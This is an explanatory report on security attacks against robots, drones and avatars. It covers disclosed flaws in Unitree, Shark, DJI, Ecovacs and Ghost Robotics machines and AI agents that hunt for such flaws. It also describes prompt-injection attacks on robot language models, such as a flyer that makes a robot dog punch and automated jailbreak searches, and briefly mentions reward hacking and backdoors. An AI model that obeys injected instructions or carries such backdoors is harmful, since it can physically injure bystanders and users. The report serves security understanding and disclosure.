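# AI-enabled attacks on autonomous systems, robots and avatars

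## What is being attacked, and what counts as an AI-enabled attack

Robots, driverless vehicles and drones are computers that move, so people can attack them as they attack any computer, by stealing a password or exploiting faulty software. They can also use attacks that wouldn't work on a laptop, such as firing a laser at a sensor or holding up a misleading sign. Artificial intelligence (AI) helps attackers find and exploit flaws, and the AI models that steer a growing number of these machines can themselves be deceived. Most public knowledge of such attacks comes from researchers who broke into robots to see whether it was possible.

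### Autonomous systems, robots and avatars

An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi, is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for some time without a person directing each step. A robot is a physical machine with sensors, motors and a computer, such as a lawnmower that maps a garden and cuts the grass on its own. Driverless vehicles and drones are also robots. Engineers define robots somewhat more strictly. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), an international standard from ISO, requires a "degree of autonomy", meaning that the machine can do its task from its own sensing without human intervention. An arm that a technician steers from another room lacks that autonomy, so ISO classes it as a "robotic device".

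The distinction matters little for security, because an attacker can hijack the arm either way. The steered arm is also a simple avatar, meaning a body through which someone or something is present elsewhere. The Avatar Symbiotic Society Consortium, a Japanese group whose member companies experiment with avatars, applies the word to remotely controlled robots and to computer-generated characters that people operate as an alter ego. For example, a teacher might give a lesson through a robot in a distant classroom. JST (2022), the Japanese science agency behind the consortium, describes a project in which people use avatars to take part in work, education and healthcare remotely. Some avatars have no human operator, and an AI model supplies their speech and gestures.

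### One home robot, from sensor to motor

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) examined the Hookii Neomow, a commercial robot lawnmower. The mower combines a camera, a LiDAR (a laser distance sensor), satellite positioning, motion sensors, a small Linux computer, Wi-Fi and its own mobile-phone modem.

A robot first has to sense its surroundings. A LiDAR sensor does this by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that takes 20 nanoseconds has travelled 6 metres there and back, which puts the surface 3 metres away. Robots rely on these distances to avoid collisions and trigger emergency stops, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software inside LiDAR units, notes that people rarely question them. An attacker can attack the sensor without a password by spoofing, which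 means sending a false light, sound or radio signal that the sensor processes as real.

Perception software then uses the dots and pixels to identify objects such as a hedge, a flower bed or a child. Neural networks do much of this work, and an attacker can compute an image, object or sound that makes the network produce the wrong output. Such an adversarial input can succeed even when the sensor works correctly.

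The next stage is planning, in which the robot chooses where to go and what to do. A mower needs little more than a route. Newer robots plan with a large language model, or with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Besides distances, these robots take in words on signs, stored conversations and documents from the web. In a prompt injection attack, the model wrongly follows instructions in text, speech or images that it processes while the robot operates.

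A control program finally turns the plan into motor commands. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) that walking and grasping often run in loops of under 10 milliseconds. An alarm that takes a few seconds is tolerable in an office network, but a walking robot would already have fallen by then. An attacker who reaches this stage can alter the controller's settings or send motor commands directly.

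All these programs exchange messages through software called middleware. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes robots as "networks of networks" for this reason. The Neomow uses the second version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used middleware framework. If the middleware does not check who sent a message, any program that gets onto the internal network can send a false sensor reading or a motor command, and the receiving program will act on it.

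The rest of the system is outside the robot's body. Anyone within range can connect over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth unless the robot requires a login. Anyone can also download the phone app and take it apart, and makers sometimes leave passwords in it. The maker's cloud service collects data from the robot and sends commands back (the Neomow reported its position every 30 seconds and its operating state every 5). A flaw in that service can expose the whole fleet, meaning all the robots that share the maker's software, cloud service or credentials. Software updates are the most powerful channel because they replace the robot's programs. Unless the robot verifies a cryptographic signature, anyone who can pose as the maker can choose what it runs. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (2024) groups the entry points of a quite different machine similarly, by firmware,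 network connection, stored data and remote control.

Together these points make up the attack surface, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not permit, and publicly listed vulnerabilities carry a CVE number.

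It helps to distinguish where an attack enters a system from the damage it causes. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is the first boundary the attacker crosses, M the method, P the path through later components and E the final effect. Suppose a delivery robot turns into a busy road. If someone put up a sign with an instruction on it and the camera read it correctly, B₀ is the scene in front of the robot, and the remedy is a rule about whose instructions the robot may follow. If someone dazzled the camera with a laser, B₀ is the sensor, and the remedy is more robust sensing. E is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't determine what to repair from the accident alone.

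### AI as the attacker's tool and as the weak part

An AI-enabled attack is one in which AI does part of the attacker's work, such as finding a flaw, computing a deceptive input or impersonating an operator. Whether the victim has an AI model that the attack exploits is a separate matter. An attack can involve either, both or neither:

| | The attack exploits ordinary software or hardware | The attack exploits an AI model in the victim |
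|---|---|---|
| **The attacker works without AI** | Opening a robot dog's control page, which has no login | Showing a robot dog a printed flyer that changes its behaviour |
| **AI does part of the attacker's work** | An AI agent finds missing passwords and unsigned updates in home robots | An AI program searches for prompts that make a robot's language model act dangerously |

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, had an open control page. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras and steer it.

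The flyer comes from a demonstration at a security conference in Taiwan, which iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reported in June 2026. A vision-language-action model controlled the robot dog, which took a fighting stance when shown a picture of a boxer and made a heart gesture when shown a picture of a smiling woman. When researchers from the company VicOne held a flyer with phrases about combat readiness in large bold type in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch. VicOne sells robot security and staged the demonstration itself, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about robots in shops.

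The lower left cell holds the lawnmower study. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent called CAI the product names of three consumer robots, and it found 38 vulnerabilities under human supervision. The team's employer, Alias Robotics, develops CAI and has an interest in its success, but most of the flaws are of a kind any specialist would recognise. The lower right cell holds RoboPAIR. According to Liu and colleagues, it automates the search for prompts that make simulated and real robots behave unsafely. Adversarial inputs usually belong there too, since an optimisation program computes them against a neural network.

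Some cases fit more than one column. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) describes a small talking robot whose software lets anyone on the same network save and apply new personality settings without logging in. The missing login check is an ordinary security flaw, but exploiting it changes the language model's instructions, so the robot talks and acts in ways its owner never asked for.

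### Why a false value can injure someone

CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack partly as an attempt to compromise a system's "integrity, availability, or confidentiality". Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. A researcher broke it in 2026 when he found he could access 13 million conversations between people and their robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). Availability means that the system works when someone needs it. Integrity means that data, commands and programs are correct and unaltered.

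A loss of integrity that would produce a wrong invoice in an office can send a wrong value to a robot's motors. *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation* (2020) describes two attacks on the data a robot receives from its sensors. In a fabrication attack, the control program requests the distance to the nearest obstacle and receives an invented value. If the true distance is 30 centimetres and the program reads 3 metres, it keeps the wheels turning, even though its code is working as designed. In a suspension attack, the attacker stops the sensor from reporting. This is a loss of availability, and the robot may hit the obstacle because the program receives no warning.

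An attacker may need to alter sensor readings only slightly. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added small, carefully timed errors to the motion-sensor readings of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and made it fall in 87% of trials. False commands are as dangerous as false readings. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a window-cleaning robot that took motor commands over Bluetooth without any login, so a stranger in range might switch off its suction while it hangs on the glass. A powered exoskeleton in the same study also accepted Bluetooth commands without authentication, and its command set included motor control, so an attack could injure the wearer.

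Robots also hurt people by accident. Engineers call protection against accidents safety and protection against attackers security. The two overlap, because a robot that misses an obstacle does the same harm whether fog or an attacker caused the mistake. But a safety mechanism built for accidents may fail against someone who looks for its gaps. *Not an Accident* (2026) examines this problem in humanoid robots and finds that earlier research paid little attention to attacks on their safety algorithms.

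### Seven layers of a humanoid robot

Surve and colleagues made the most detailed early catalogue of attacks relevant to humanoids, robots built roughly in human shape. Their search returned 530 papers. They kept 89, drew from them 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences, and sorted these into seven layers, a scheme they adapted from the standard layered model of computer networks. Their entries divide as follows:

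| Layer | What belongs to it | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Motors, structure, power | 5 | 5 |
| Sensing and perception | Turning physical signals into data | 5 | 5 |
| Data processing | Real-time loops and computation | 4 | 4 |
| Middleware | Messages between components | 4 | 4 |
| Decision-making | Planning and reasoning | 11 | 7 |
| Application | Task programs, remote interfaces, updates | 5 | 5 |
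| Social interface | Speech, gesture, dealings with people | 5 | 5 |

The attacks are concentrated in decision-making, the only layer with fewer defences than attacks, but this is partly a result of how they were counted. One of the 11 entries, reward hacking, needs no attacker because it is a training fault in which a robot collects its reward without doing the task. Two more are based on the same experiment, in which researchers planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on) in the model guiding a robot arm. Malicious updates are also counted under decision-making, although updates otherwise belong to the application layer.

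A larger problem is that researchers carried out most of the 39 attacks on cars, drones, industrial arms or single components, and Surve and colleagues inferred that humanoids with similar parts would be vulnerable too. Mayoral-Vilches objects that a field with hardly any real attacks has too little to systematise. Instead, he took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid and found that it was continually sending data to outside servers. He grants that the layers are a useful vocabulary, and that seems the right use for them, because the model can serve as a checklist of places to look however many attacks fall in each row.

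Attacks cluster elsewhere in other counts. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack records, mostly on robots run by large general-purpose AI models. Of these, 29 involved perception and 29 involved the interface that turns a model's output into action, with some records in both groups. Only 2 directly concerned the robot's memory and other stored context. They warn that such numbers reflect what researchers choose to study, not how likely an attack is.

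Academic papers concentrate on the AI model, but publicly disclosed flaws suggest that a burglar or a spy would probably try the network first. Modern Robotics reports on a database of such flaws that a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened in December 2026. Of its 1,134 assessed records on robots, drones and their AI software, 897 describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only 8 describe ones that require touching the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker can use without a login or any action by the user.

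### Demonstrations and incidents

A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out under agreed conditions, while an incident is an attack on a victim who did not agree to it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a researcher took full control of a Unitree G1, starting from a Bluetooth connection. The same steps against a stranger's robot would be an incident. A demonstration shows that an attack works on a particular machine and software version, but not how often anyone tries it. Surve and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no major public attack on a humanoid. This offers little reassurance, because few humanoids were in use and an owner whose robot falls over may never learn whether an attack caused it.

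Research on live cloud services falls between a laboratory test and an attack. The owners of the 68,000 robots in the TechSpot story had not agreed to a test, but the person who could read their conversations was looking for a flaw to report. Such access proves that machines in people's homes were exposed, which a laboratory test cannot do, but it does not show that anyone meant harm. The number of machines exposed is also easy to mistake for the number attacked. In a case that Modern Robotics describes, a researcher monitored one region of the cloud service behind Shark's robot vacuums for a day and saw about 674,000 machines give a reply linked to the remote-command feature he had exploited. He had taken control of only one machine, which he had bought himself.

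## How attackers get into robots through wireless links, cloud accounts and updates

Attackers can usually get into a robot through the channels its owner uses: the radio link for setting it up, the online account for steering it from a phone, and the updates that keep it working. Each channel can let attackers in if the maker's software doesn't check who is at the other end. AI attackers use the same channels as human ones, and in 2026 researchers described several break-ins in enough detail to follow step by step.

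### Through Bluetooth into a humanoid

A new robot needs a network's name and password to join Wi-Fi. Many makers have a phone app send these to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio. The robot has to accept a connection before it has an owner, which makes the setup channel a good place for an attacker to start.

Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, studied the Unitree G1 humanoid for about three months and published a chain of flaws under the name UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. To exploit the chain, an attacker needed to be within Bluetooth range of the robot and have a free Unitree account. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) retells the steps from Laflamme's report.

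The attacker's device first requests the secret key that protects the robot's setup commands. Bluetooth devices normally establish trust by pairing, but the G1 sent the key without pairing. The key was encrypted, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. This design would have been reasonable if the service had checked that the requester owned the robot, but it decrypted the key for any logged-in account.

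With the key, the attacker could pose as the owner and make the robot join a Wi-Fi network of the attacker's choosing. The final step used a buffer overflow, a decades-old type of bug in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold and the excess overwrites other memory. This let Laflamme run his own commands as root, the account with unlimited rights, on the Linux computer that controls the G1's walking.

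The robot places its programs at random memory addresses, so he needed a second flaw to find the right one. The G1's chatbot lets users upload files as background knowledge, but it barely checked the names it stored them under, so an upload could end up in a folder that another program trusted. Someone already on the robot's network can get root access through this flaw alone, without Bluetooth. Although the flaw is in an AI feature, the attack exploits careless file handling and doesn't deceive the AI model.

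Root access gave Laflamme control of the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. He warns that an intruder could also replace the vision models or switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms. A hijacked G1 can use its own Bluetooth radio to repeat the attack on another G1 in range, so Laflamme calls the chain "wormable". His test with two robots in one room showed that the attack can pass from one to the other, but not that it would spread through a warehouse full of them.

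Unitree had to fix flaws in both its cloud service and the robot's firmware. In July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, it made the cloud service check ownership before releasing a key. This stops the attack as he demonstrated it, although The Hacker News points out that someone who already holds a robot's key can still use the rest of the chain. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware version fixed the flaws inside the robot. According to Modern Robotics, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the chain, but Laflamme has not checked it himself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the Spanish national cybersecurity agency's entry on the Bluetooth chain, lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable on the G1 EDU, the model Laflamme tested. Any G1 EDU that nobody has updated since the summer still has the firmware flaws.

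Laflamme's attack was the second to break in through the Bluetooth Wi-Fi setup of Unitree robots. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the first, UniPwn, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. It worked on two robot dogs and two humanoids, including the G1, and it also gave root access and could spread from robot to robot. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the problems, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Laflamme published a different set of flaws eleven months after that announcement.

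Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that the G1 robot sent its internal messages unencrypted, so anyone on the same network could read them. Its remote-connection software also did not verify that servers were genuine, so an intruder on the network could impersonate a legitimate service.

### One vacuum's certificate, valid for the others

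The researcher who watched Shark's cloud service for a day, who publishes as tokay0, attacked from much further away. He needed one Shark vacuum and the skill to extract its digital certificate. The vacuum uses this file to prove its identity to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud platform that relays messages between the vacuums and their maker, SharkNinja.

A company that uses AWS writes a policy setting out what each certificate's holder may do. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that SharkNinja never limited each certificate to its own vacuum. Anyone who extracted a certificate could read messages from other Shark vacuums in the same AWS region and send them commands, which the vacuums ran as root. On models with the necessary hardware, the attacker could access the live camera and the stored map of the home. The attacker could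 also get the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored unencrypted.

*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security company Finite State, calling the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or machine may do. Unitree's cloud service had the same weakness because it identified the logged-in account but did not check whether that account owned the robot. Stronger passwords or better encryption would not have helped in either case.

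The researcher counted the serial numbers of 1,517,605 machines, and roughly 674,000 of them (44%) replied during his day of monitoring. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

Laflamme described his dealings with Unitree as close to ideal, but tokay0's experience with SharkNinja was worse. tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026 and received an acknowledgement on 12 March. In July the company promised him a fix by 10 July but missed that date, and he published his method later that month while the flaw was still open. Rogerson dates the patch to 20 July, twenty weeks after the report. SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the problem. Owners had nothing to install, because the company only had to change permissions in its own AWS account. A maker can fix a cloud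 flaw for its whole fleet at once, but it can't do that for the flaws inside the G1.

DJI, the drone maker, had made a similar mistake with its Romo vacuum. According to Fortune (2026), software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new Romo with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to their cameras, microphones and floor plans. He reported the flaw. According to Tom's Hardware, DJI patched it within weeks and later paid him $30,000.

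Azdoufal was a professional, so the case doesn't show that a complete beginner could have done it. But he wasn't looking for a vulnerability, and AI did much of the tedious work of decoding an undocumented protocol. AI agents that deliberately search for such flaws go a step further.

### Intruders in the operator's session

The Vision 60 robot dog is vulnerable to attack over the Wi-Fi network that connects it to its operator. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its control app, and INCIBE disclosed them on 27 July in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). The attacker has to be on the robot's internal or local network, and the advisory does not explain how an outsider would gain access to it.

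The missing login on the control page gives an intruder access to the cameras and steering. According to INCIBE, the intruder can also manage the satellite positioning and LiDAR sensors and trigger the emergency stop. Control of the emergency stop lets an intruder choose when and where a robot stops patrolling, even though a stop command is harmless in a car park.

A second flaw lets an intruder with a modified copy of the app join a session that is already running. The intruder can watch the video and partly interact with the robot, while the real operator stays connected and notices nothing.

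The third flaw instead lets an attacker shut out the operator. Messages between the app and the robot carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them or whether anyone has altered them. Someone on the same network can therefore intercept and change them, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. INCIBE warns that the attacker can disconnect the operator, take over the connection and keep the operator from regaining control. If the only stop button at hand is in the app, the operator loses that too.

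INCIBE rated the first and third flaws 8.7 and the second 7.7 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The second scored lower only because it is harder to exploit. These scores measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability but not injury, so a flaw in a robot that can walk into someone would score the same as an equivalent flaw in an office printer.

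The advisory reported no solution, and Modern Robotics found that this was still the case in early December. The previous October, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already listed one critical and two high-severity flaws in an earlier version. Campazas Vega and Álvarez Aparicio were among the finders of both sets of flaws.

### Forged updates

An intruder who hijacks a session may lose the robot when the connection ends, but altered firmware stays on the machine.

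CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes base stations for Ecovacs vacuums that did not validate firmware updates. The robot and its station connected over Wi-Fi with a password that anyone could derive from the robot's serial number, so an attacker could use the connection to send the station a malicious update. The severity rating for the update flaw is based on an attacker who already has high privileges, so a passer-by could not have done this in one step. Dennis Giese, Braelynn Luedtke and Chris Anderson reported the problems. Ecovacs released fixes for all affected devices by July 2025, and CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

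Unitree encrypted its updates, but in a way that outsiders could decrypt. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026) states that an attacker can obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robot trust the result. Encryption was the wrong protection because it hides a package's contents, and with the kind Unitree used, anyone who can decrypt a package can also change it and encrypt it again. A digital signature would solve the problem, because the maker signs with a private key that never leaves the company and the robot needs only a public key to check the signature.

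The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. According to NIST's entry, however, nobody had publicly documented a way to insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. An attacker could forge the package but still had to deliver it, perhaps by persuading the owner to install it or by selling a robot that already contained it. The weak encryption was of more immediate use for finding flaws, since anyone who can decrypt firmware can search it for them. According to Paganini, researchers had broken Unitree's firmware encryption years before Laflamme's work on the G1, which drew on that break.

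### Counting disclosed flaws

A few robots from a few makers are a small basis for general claims. The DEF CON-linked database, which a group called the Robotic Hacking Community opened on 2 December 2026, is a larger one. Modern Robotics reports these results from the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, drones and their AI software: an attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
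| Robots only: the attack needs no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots only: there is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only: the flaw could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The figure on fixes is the most worrying, since the equivalent for AI software is 90%. It doesn't mean that half of all known robot flaws remain open, because a maker may repair a flaw without saying so, or announce a repair that nobody has checked, as happened with the G1's firmware. But owners can do little about a flaw if they can't find out whether a fix exists.

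The figure on physical safety depends most on judgement. The group stresses that the 81 cases are its own assessment, not proven attacks. The group also has ties to VicOne, the security company behind the flyer demonstration in Taiwan, and VicOne benefits from concern about robots. VicOne helped to build the database. Its researchers also organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the group's description on CTFtime, a website about hacking competitions. These ties are a reason to check how the group decided which flaws are dangerous, but less of a reason to doubt that the flaws exist.

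Even a perfect database of this kind would count flaws, not the robots they affect. The Vision 60 advisory of July 2026 produced three CVE numbers and UniBLEed produced two. The Shark flaw affected a far larger fleet but had no CVE number when tokay0 published it, so a catalogue built only on CVE numbers would have missed it. He says SharkNinja questioned whether the flaw deserved one. A model that many laboratories own will also have more entries than an obscure one, even if the obscure one is less secure.

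The CVE list leaves out risk, impact and information about fixes by design. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a forum discussion about an earlier catalogue from Alias Robotics, quotes the CVE programme's explanation of this. Anyone compiling a robot vulnerability database has to add this information from other sources or estimate it.

It is even harder to establish how often attackers use a flaw. INCIBE's advisory on the Vision 60 lists "No" under exploitation for all three flaws, but that can reflect only what someone has noticed and reported. One of the flaws lets an intruder join a session unseen, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

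### Attacks on people who had not agreed to them

Very few malicious attacks on civilian robots are publicly known. The best-known case happened in May 2024, when strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities within a few days. That October, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the intruders had driven the vacuums around and shouted abuse through their speakers. Ecovacs attributed the break-ins to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites until some work. If the company was right, the intruders logged in as the owners, and a database of robot flaws would not list the attacks.

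In April 2025, Unitree responded to reports of a backdoor in one of its products, a cloud tunnel through which outsiders could reach the robot. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes the company's statement that hackers had illegally obtained the tunnel service's management key and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. Unitree is unlikely to have invented damage to its customers' robots, but it had a reason to blame intruders because a US congressman was calling the tunnel a national security threat at the time. "Hackers" could also mean researchers as well as criminals.

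Most other well-known cases are different. Azdoufal could look into thousands of homes, but he had gained access by accident and reported it. Tokay0 and Laflamme attacked robots under their own control. Their work shows that a stranger could have done serious harm, and in Shark's case could have done so for months after the company knew of the flaw.

Nobody can calculate a rate of attacks from two incidents, one known through a news investigation and the other through a company's statement. The true number of attacks could be close to two or many times higher. The Ecovacs intruders revealed themselves by shouting, but if they had only watched through the cameras, the owners might never have found out.

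## How AI finds and combines flaws in robots

An AI hacking agent can now do in hours parts of the work that took Laflamme months on the Unitree G1, but people still have to help with the hardest steps and handle the hardware. The agent is a language model with tools that let it scan a network, take an app apart, run a program and read the result. It also keeps notes on what it has tried.

### The loop of a hacking agent

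In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents to find flaws in operating systems, web applications and the firmware of small devices. They describe a five-phase loop. On a robot that takes commands over Bluetooth, the loop might run as follows.

The agent first lists the robot's radio services, network ports, phone app and cloud addresses. It then narrows the search to the likeliest kinds of flaw, such as missing logins, and forms a specific guess, for example that the robot obeys a phone it has never paired with. It tests the guess by sending a harmless command, perhaps a request for the software version. If the robot rejects the command, the agent revises the guess and tries again. A reply confirms the flaw, which the agent can then report or combine with others. For instance, a password in the phone app might open the cloud service, which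 might list other people's robots.

Testing matters because many of the guesses are wrong. Bajaj and colleagues' agent found blank encryption keys in one firmware image and reported a Bluetooth vulnerability. When the researchers asked for proof, it examined captured radio traffic and withdrew the finding, because the device wasn't encrypting anything and so the code with the blank keys never ran. When the researchers asked only for a list of flaws, without testing, the agent mostly produced guesses that nobody could confirm.

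With firmware, the agent's first step was to identify the open-source components inside. Device makers often ship old copies of these components and miss later fixes, so publicly known flaws may remain. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of agents that examine security chips, describes a system called FirmAgent that takes a different approach. FirmAgent feeds firmware many random inputs to find where outside data enters, then has language models trace where the data goes.

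Physical devices slow an agent down because it can't start a hundred copies of them, as it can with a web application, or pick them up. Bajaj and colleagues' agent asked them to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, recommended brands and models, and needed a person to handle the devices. It also got stuck on a real flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many robots use. It spent two days failing to turn the flaw into a working attack, until a human expert thought of using an unrelated networking component to delay one step. The agent then completed most of the rest. The team used models from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may need less help.

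Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on robot software in *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*. Their agents solved a hacking exercise built on ROS, the robot middleware, in all five attempts. This shows that the unfamiliar software is not much of an obstacle, but the exercise was designed to be solvable, and a commercial robot may not have a flaw that the agents can exploit.

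### Thirty-eight reported flaws in three home robots

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics tested three home robots with their AI agent, CAI. Starting with only the robots' names, CAI found their network and radio interfaces, tested them for weaknesses and built working attacks where it could. Human operators guided the process and stepped in for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud service.

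| Robot | Reported flaws | What the agent reached | What remained unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Full control of the mower's computer, and the maker's message server with 267 mowers connected | The effect of a false command on another owner's mower |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Owners' email addresses and usage records, a company mailbox, and a Bluetooth link without a login | Two programming errors, one of which might reverse a motor setting |
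| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | 16 working Bluetooth commands, including movement and factory reset | An open debugging port, and a leak of another company's product data |

The attack on the lawnmower shows how an agent can combine flaws to get from one robot to a whole connected fleet. On the local network, CAI found a debugging service that gave anyone full control of the mower's computer. A file there held the password for the server that relays messages between the mowers and Hookii, and every mower used the same password. The agent used it to get onto the server, whose administration page still had its factory login. It then used that page to list 267 mowers and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them.

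On the exoskeleton, the agent found that each device's cloud identifier was its Bluetooth address written backwards. Anyone who picked up the Bluetooth signal could work out the identifier and use it to request the owner's email address and walking history from the cloud service. The agent also found a password for the company's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 messages, and the team downloaded the 20 most recent.

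Some of the study's larger claims do not hold up. Its abstract says that finding the 38 flaws would once have taken months of specialised research, but the team's own estimate for human experts is 33 hours, or roughly four working days. The agent needed about 7 hours in total. An outside human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours, which provides a real comparison for that robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that three agents working in parallel could have covered all three robots in roughly 3 hours. If so, CAI saved a few hours on the exoskeleton. The researchers also say that their timings are approximate and not controlled measurements.

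The total of 38 also comes from a loose count. The team found two of the exoskeleton's flaws by reading its code and has no working attack for either. It inferred the window cleaner's open debugging port from the chip's usual factory settings, and it saw the leak of another company's data once but could not reproduce it. Two more entries concern privacy law. Without these six, 32 remain, and some overlap. For example, two entries cover the mower's unencrypted connection.

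Outsiders have little against which to check the rest. The team scored the severity of the flaws itself and chose not to apply for CVE numbers, arguing that the system does little to get products repaired. A later paper, *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), attributes all 38 flaws to the lawnmower, which had only 9. The company also sells a robot defence product, the Robot Immune System, and the original study ends by arguing that robots need AI defenders of that kind.

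The study also claims that anyone with such tools can now attack robots, but it didn't test this. The team members were security specialists, including Laflamme. Its account of the exoskeleton begins "Supported by CAI, we identified 12 vulnerabilities", which describes CAI more as an assistant than as an independent attacker.

Despite these objections, the main result holds: an agent that started with three product names helped specialists find severe, basic flaws in all three products within a working day. It also combined several of the flaws into a way to reach other people's machines. A larger sample is needed to tell how typical these robots are. But the exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted motor commands from strangers, which is dangerous no matter how long an expert would have taken to notice.

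### An agent on board the Unitree G1

The same company had already run CAI inside a robot in 2025, when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed it on the main computer of a Unitree G1 and directed it at Unitree's servers. Human researchers had found the way into the robot, through the Bluetooth flaw behind UniPwn. The agent started from inside the robot, which already had a trusted connection to Unitree.

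CAI listed the robot's live connections and identified the servers at the other end. It tried to log in to a message server anonymously, but the server rejected the login. CAI then prepared sessions using the robot's own certificate, which the team held back for ethical reasons. It also wrote a plan of possible attacks, including false messages, hijacked video and tampered updates. It did not break into Unitree's cloud.

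The paper's language goes well beyond this. It calls the robot a platform for "weaponised cyber operations" and refers to attacks "operating at machine speed without human intervention". But it reports only one login attempt, which failed, and people decided how far the agent could go. The abstract of the longer G1 report by Mayoral-Vilches is more accurate, saying that the agent served "to map and prepare exploitation". The shorter paper is also careless in places. A table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, although the text describes secret Bluetooth keys that are the same in every unit.

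The experiment showed that a humanoid has enough computing power and network access to host a hacking agent. An intruder who takes over a robot gains a computer behind the owner's firewall, with credentials that the maker's servers accept. The experiment stopped before testing whether those credentials give further access, which depends on the servers.

### The hobbyist and the DJI vacuums

Azdoufal accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums, the best-known case of someone outside the security business reaching other people's robots with the help of AI. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, according to TechRadar.

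There is good evidence of access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums. In *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, the blogger exde601e (2026) quotes The Verge's reporter, who watched a live demonstration. Thousands of vacuums each sent data every three seconds, including their serial numbers and the rooms they were cleaning. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* adds that the vacuums' IP addresses revealed their approximate locations.

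DJI told Popular Science that it had found the problem through an internal review in late January 2026 and installed patches automatically on 8 and 10 February. DJI's account does not mention Azdoufal, although The Verge had contacted the company after he shared his findings. After the patches, Azdoufal found more weaknesses, one of which The Verge considered too severe to publish, according to TechSpot.

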